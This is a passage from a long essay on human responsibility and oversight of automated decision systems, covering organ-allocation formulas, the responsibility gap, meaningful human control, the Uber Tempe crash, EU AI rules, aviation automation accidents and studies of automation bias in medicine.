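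People also apply their own standards unevenly. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgments. These formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because they used the same weights every time. This is good evidence that consistency improves predictions. But Goldberg could check each judgment against a diagnosis, and no such test exists for how much a year of a young person's life should count compared with a year of an older person's.

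A formula also applies its mistakes consistently. The five-year limit affected patients across the country, whereas one doctor's bias affects that doctor's patients, and another doctor may have the opposite bias. Another fault led the models to predict that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score during its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

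Critics found both problems because the weights were fixed. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the implausible results and called for transparency. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team built a web calculator that lets anyone change a patient's age and see how the score changes. Nobody can test a doctor's private judgment on thousands of imaginary patients. Developers can also test written weights before using them. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes simulations that compared ranking patients by need, by survival after a transplant and by the difference between the two.

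In practice, though, patients could not easily inspect the score. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of it by accident and found that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations complained that the weights were still unclear and asked for the score to include quality of life.

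Written weights also favour aims that are easy to count. Many people think that someone born with liver disease has a stronger claim than someone who drank heavily, but Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide the size of the penalty for drinking. They argue that a formula based on data can look neutral, which lets officials agree on it without debating the moral choices it contains. If the public would reject a weight once it was written down, that is also a reason for doctors not to apply it privately.

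Written weights are therefore the better starting point for allocating scarce organs, provided that patients can see them and somebody has the power to change them. An official review of the liver scheme proposed several changes along these lines. The patient charity PSC Support welcomed the draft's proposals for a public calculator, an appeals process and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor in *NLOS*, its September 2025 response. The charity also said that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics from 2023, would help lead its implementation.

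Pressure from doctors and families has since changed the rules for another organ, the heart. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rules placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and that children waited five times as long. NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

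Some room for judgment may be useful while a formula has known faults. The score determines who is offered a liver from a donor who died by brain-stem death, while individual centres allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support says the centres' discretion has let doctors help some of the patients whom the score disadvantages, and it wants the arrangement to continue until the new scheme has proved fair. An appeals process could also help these patients, and do so more openly, if the panel had to publish its reasons. Without that requirement, it might mainly help patients who are good at arguing their case.

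## Answering for the outcome

Answering for the outcome is the fifth role that people keep, and it does not pass to a machine just because the machine performs well. An appeals panel that publishes its reasons, for example, gives patients someone to question. But an organisation can easily name a person to answer for a machine without giving that person much influence over it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

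People use the word "responsible" in at least four senses. Causal responsibility means having produced an outcome. The birds that stopped both engines of Flight 1549 were causally responsible for the landing on the Hudson. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, and legal responsibility concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay.

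The best-known US rule about a pilot's responsibility, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary, but must then send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. A related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also combines responsibility with the authority needed to carry it out. It makes an airline captain responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft, and gives the captain full control over the flight.

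If the software in a US airliner accepts a false sensor reading and pitches the nose down, injuring a passenger before the captain can recover, the four kinds of responsibility do not all fall on the same party.

| Kind | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What produced the injury? | The sensor, the software and the dive |
| Role | Whose job was it to keep the passenger safe? | The captain's, among others |
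| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Perhaps an engineer who ignored a known fault, but not a captain who had no warning |
| Legal | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | Perhaps the manufacturer or the airline, even if nobody deserves blame |

Some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*).

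A regulation can give a captain authority but not the knowledge needed to use it. The Boeing 737 MAX pilots had final authority over aircraft whose manual did not describe the automatic function that was pushing the nose down. They still had the duties of their role, but it would be harsh to blame them for misunderstanding a function the manufacturer had left out of the manual.

### The responsibility gap

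If blame requires control, it may be hard to find anyone to blame for the actions of a machine that learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some of those actions there is nobody. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they control it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between suitable alternatives.
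2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operating manual passes control to the user. If a candle used normally burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do.
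4. Users often can't supervise it either, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them or operates where no expert is available.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and holding anyone responsible for them would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually approach the best possible, but the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors on the way. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It therefore has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

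One objection to the third step is that most people would blame an owner who let a dangerous dog run loose, even though the owner could not predict the day on which it would bite. Similarly, a lift manufacturer might know that one passenger in 10,000 will wait half an hour, and could add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors and so cannot settle who is responsible. That may be true of a single error, but a manufacturer can still be to blame for accepting too many of them. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers properly.

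Critics can also object that he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. One of his examples shows why he should separate them. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the loss, just as taxes and insurance spread the losses from many accidents. Victims can therefore be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

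A third reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. He rightly says that requiring a specialist to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose. But the people who introduced the system knew about the false alarms, and they can answer for whether patients were warned and offered a second test.

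The argument applies best to machines that go on learning while in use. Developers can instead stop the training and test each version before releasing it. They may still be unable to explain a particular decision, but they can measure how often the system fails and under what conditions. A narrow gap remains, because nobody deserves blame if the developers tested a system thoroughly and told users its limits, and it then caused harm in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Engineers faced the same situation with bridges long before machine learning.

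### Tracking and tracing

A more common problem is that several people each have part of the control that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this with an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for such control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to control what happens.

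They propose two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to suit.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

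A system can fail the tracking condition while giving the right answers. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition extends an ordinary idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With a machine, it may trace back to a designer, a manager or a buyer. The same person must understand both the machine's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though several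 people were involved. Such a gap can arise even if the machine has not learned anything.

Suppose hospital software proposes a drug to prevent strokes, and a doctor has to approve it. One way to check tracking is to change one fact at a time. If the patient's kidneys were weaker, would the dose fall? If the patient feared bleeding more than a stroke, would the proposal change? The software may have no field for the patient's fears, but the software and the doctor together can still meet the tracking condition if the doctor asks the patient and can change the prescription. To check tracing, the hospital has to find out whether the doctor knows what the software leaves out and accepts responsibility for the decision.

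| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor knows the software's limits, asks the patient and adjusts the dose | Met | Met by the doctor |
| The doctor approves every proposal without reading it | Fails when the software lacks a relevant fact | Doubtful, because the doctor may not know the limits |
| The software responds to everything relevant, but the doctor relies on the supplier to answer for it and the supplier relies on the doctor | Met | Not met, unless somebody else has both kinds of understanding |
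| The software renews low-risk prescriptions alone, within limits that a pharmacist set and regularly checks | Met within those limits | Met by the pharmacist |

The pharmacist has better control than the second doctor, even though the doctor is involved in every prescription and the pharmacist in none. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a person can control a system from a distance. They also hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check reasonably easy. A hospital could therefore be at fault for buying software that its doctors cannot question, even before anyone prescribes the wrong dose.

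The account leaves open how reliably a system must respond, and whose reasons count when a patient, a doctor and a health service disagree. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, because the operator takes the blame.

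Her first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the part of the system where the accident began.

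Her second case, the Air France 447 crash, shows how official standards can produce the same effect. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the handover itself, so if that goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Crew members then accidentally transferred steering between stations, and the label showing which station had control was too small for them to notice. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and set aside nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version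 of the system on more ships.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. That is plausible, but she chose a few cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

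### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. Elish discussed the crash when criminal charges were only a possibility, so the later case against Vasquez is a useful test of her idea.

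The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US accident investigators, gives this sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg, whom it classifies at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard |
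| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left |

Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. At 40 miles per hour a car travels about 70 feet in 1.2 seconds, so even an alert person who waited for the system to recognise the danger would have had almost no chance of stopping. But Vasquez's job as the operator was to watch the road the whole time. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

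Phone records showed Vasquez had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether they were watching the road. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

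The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

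Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez could have braked or steered, and she was able to watch the road for most of the drive, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But she had no say over the disabled automatic braking, the missing colleague or the unwatched cameras, and the people who did faced no criminal charges. She deserved some of the blame, but they should have shared it. The NTSB's ranking of causes does not justify how the blame was divided, because the agency states that it does not assign fault or blame.

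After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's automatic braking available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes, so they also show that Uber held much of the control.

### What the person in the loop is for

Employers and lawmakers who require a person in the loop often don't say why. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, and one person may serve several at once.

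| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and biased results, or fit a decision to an unusual case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Ensure that people affected are not treated as objects |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
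| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people to use the system |

The abilities a person in the loop needs depend on their purpose. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions only needs to understand them. Someone who is there only to absorb liability just has to be present. A company that wants a person to absorb liability has an obvious reason to describe the role as error correction.

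Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud and to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but even if human review explains the entire improvement, the reviewers still approved many false accusations.

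Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the person in the loop is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design and the person's training and workload. They take no general position on whether people should be kept in the loop. They hold that an overseer can fairly bear responsibility for a decision if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it.

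### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
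- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under the EU AI Act, when some systems identify a person by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

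These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but their regulators must take its requirements into account in their own rules. The Act also excludes purely military systems and conventional rule-based automation, so it would cover neither the Patriot batteries nor an ordinary autopilot.

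On paper, Article 14 nearly meets the four requirements of power, information, judgment and time. It explicitly covers the first three but sets no minimum time for each decision. A hospital could buy software with an excellent override button and then give its doctors so many cases that they have no time to use it. Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft for mixing two purposes, preventing errors and protecting dignity, in a framework designed for product safety. The final Article 14 still aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights together.

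Ben Green raised a more basic objection in 2022. He examined more than forty policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. As Crootof and colleagues report, he argues that such requirements therefore "legitimize" the use of faulty algorithms without fixing their flaws. Green proposes that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

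The Michigan figures support Green's worry. If the state had used reviewers from the start, it could have told the public that a person checked every accusation, even though 44% of them were false. But the figures also show that reviewers can be much better than nothing, so his argument is a reason to test oversight rather than abolish it.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow the advice of a system that discriminated as the advice of a fair one. This is good evidence that adding a professional to the loop does not by itself remove bias. It is weaker evidence about Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the participants were not working under the training, tools and authority that the law will require.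 Nobody can measure the effect of those duties in practice until organisations have to comply with them.

### Who pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and replaces rules from 1985. Under both versions, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. The new version makes several changes that matter for automated systems:

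- Software counts as a product, including AI, whether it comes inside a device or on its own. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
- Courts must consider how a product's ability to go on learning affects its safety.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update that safety required.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
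- A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The company can try to disprove it.

The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. For compensation, this closes much of Matthias's gap without assuming that the manufacturer could have predicted each action. However, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data, so the executive on the 34th floor would get no compensation for the missed meeting.

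It also keeps an older rule that limits the moral crumple zone. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A doctor's careless approval would not reduce what the maker of defective prescribing software owed the patient, although the maker might be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. Negligence claims against a doctor or hospital still depend on each country's law, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI and fault.

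### More than a name on a form

Compensation does not settle who deserves blame or who must prevent the next accident. The four requirements from Crootof and colleagues are a good starting point for those questions. The table applies them to three people or crews who had the last chance to stop a machine.

| | Power | Information | Judgment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | Could brake or steer | Could see the road | Knew the system | Probably enough, if she had been watching |
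| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | Could stop the launch | Lacked a wider picture of air traffic | Had learned to trust the system | About a minute |
| A doctor with 240 automated prescriptions to approve in two hours | Can reject any of them | Can open each patient's record | Qualified | 30 seconds each |

Vasquez comes closest to meeting all four, so some blame is fair. The Patriot crew could have stopped the launch but had little basis for deciding to, so more of the responsibility belongs to those who trained and equipped them.

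If a doctor has two hours to sign 240 prescriptions and a proper check takes three minutes, the doctor can check only 40 of them. The other 200 signatures show only that somebody was logged in. The doctor should still object to the workload, and is to blame for signing any prescription that looked wrong at a glance. But whoever set the workload has decided that most prescriptions will go unchecked, and should answer for that decision.

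The person must also know in advance that they are responsible, as the tracing condition requires, because someone who learns this only after an accident had no reason to prepare. And they must be able to use their power without being punished for it. A doctor whose manager complains about every rejected prescription has only limited freedom to use the override button.

Responsibility must also extend to the people who designed, bought and staffed the system, each for the part they controlled. One person's share does not cancel another's, so blaming Uber's managers for the disabled brakes would not excuse Vasquez for looking away. People can be responsible for a system without being present while it runs. A pharmacist who sets the limits for automatic renewals, reviews the results every week and can switch the software off is better placed to answer for it than a doctor who signs 240 prescriptions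 in an afternoon.

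## Why people often fail at the tasks left to them

People who argue for keeping a person in the loop assume that the person can do the tasks the machine leaves to them. But someone with authority, information and time may still fail at those tasks. Psychologists have doubted the assumption since the 1940s, and accidents, experiments and hospital records support much of their doubt.

### Bainbridge's ironies

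*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks they cannot automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job, and most of the work is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

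Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. To raise the temperature of a tank by ten degrees, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends it swinging around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may lose the sense of how much to adjust and when, and perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

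Mental skill also depends on practice. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they forget most of what they only heard in a classroom. In 1983, Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the knowledge of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire it.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who must take over within seconds has only the information on the display.

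She also argues that when a computer makes a decision faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person cannot confirm in real time that the decision is correct. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and that judgment is a poor basis for overruling the computer if engineers brought it in because human judgment was inadequate.

This goes too far as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the shortest route through 30 towns, but easy to see that a proposed route leaves one out. The argument holds where checking takes as much work as deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, suggests that medicine has both kinds of task. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as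 reaching one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis.

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience and a few small studies, and later evidence supports some of her points better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

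### Two hours at a clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more echoes as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out why. A pointer moved one step each second around a blank clock face. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours.

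| Half-hour | Double jumps missed |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 26% |
| Third | 27% |
| Fourth | 28% |

Nearly all the decline came within the first hour. Mackworth largely prevented it by telling people after each jump whether they had caught it, or by having them rest every other half-hour.

Bainbridge cites this research for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's figures show a milder decline than she describes, since people still caught 72% of the jumps at the end. But his signals came every two and a half minutes on average, while a pilot may wait an entire career for a particular failure. Pilots also have other things to do and a colleague to talk to, so his figures cannot be applied directly to them, and they might do better or worse.

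Bainbridge proposed using an alarm to detect rare faults, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and without reliable airspeed readings.

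The aircraft was flying normally, and the readings recovered within about a minute. The crew needed only to hold a suitable pitch and engine power until then. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling back on the stick. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

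The French accident investigators' final report of 2012 closely fits Bainbridge's account. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude, because the autopilot normally does that flying. They had to take over instantly, with no time to work out what was happening. The cockpit also had no display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall directly.

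The stall warning misled the crew. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

One crash cannot show how often pilots fail at such a handover. The investigators also examined more than a dozen earlier cases of false speed readings in cruise on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Those crews all kept control, although many did not follow the written procedure. Still, the design relied on every crew keeping control. A computer could instead have held the last pitch and power for a minute while the pilots assessed the situation.

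### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, which relied on a single sensor.

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS depended on how pilots would respond to a failure. Aircraft manufacturers classify each failure by its likely effect once the crew has responded. A "major" failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one must happen less than once in a billion hours and must not result from any single fault. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within about four seconds, so it rated the failure as major in normal flight.

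The classification leaves almost no room for human error:

rate of catastrophes = rate of the failure × share of crews who fail to control it

If a failure happens once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 fails to handle it, a catastrophe happens once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate. The limit would allow no more than one crew in 10,000 to fail, and nobody had shown that crews were that reliable. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

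On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same false reading set off a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and warnings about speed and altitude. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the warnings that a failed sensor would also set off.

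Boeing then told pilots to turn off the electric motor that moves the tail. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same problem did so. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail too hard to move with the manual wheel. The pilots turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The second crash is stronger evidence against Boeing's assumption than the first, because this crew had been told about the failure.

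A different crew had saved the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and they used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore control the failure, but not reliably or within seconds. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS so that pilots have much less to handle. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

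### Following wrong advice

Crews on the 737 MAX tried to counteract an automated system that was wrong, but people more often go along with one. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 breast X-rays. For each X-ray, the researchers chose a category on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

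| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so part of the gap between the columns may reflect the benefit of correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. A study of 223 health professionals did include a no-advice baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

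Whether such advice is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. If people are right a share *a* of the time with correct advice, *b* with wrong advice and *u* with none, advice improves their results on average when

share of advice that is wrong < (a − u) ÷ (a − b)

If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 70% unaided, the limit is (79.7 − 70) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8), or about 16%. A system that was wrong 30% of the time, as in the experiment, would then lower their accuracy. One that was wrong 5% of the time would raise it, although they would still follow most of its mistakes.

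A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 breast screenings with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

Training can protect people from wrong advice that contradicts evidence they know how to interpret. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an estimated risk of cancer. Wrong estimates cut the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3% among junior trainees, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among senior trainees. However, the estimates were off by 33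 to 80 percentage points and the text already described the image, so someone who knew the rules could spot the contradiction more easily than Dratsch's radiologists could.

### Doctors and a faulty language model

General training in AI seems to give less protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

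In the trial, doctors given error-free recommendations from the model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. Half of the recommendations in the faulty set were correct, so if both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases they affected. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had taken the course, so it did not prevent the problem, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

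Automation may not be the whole cause. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

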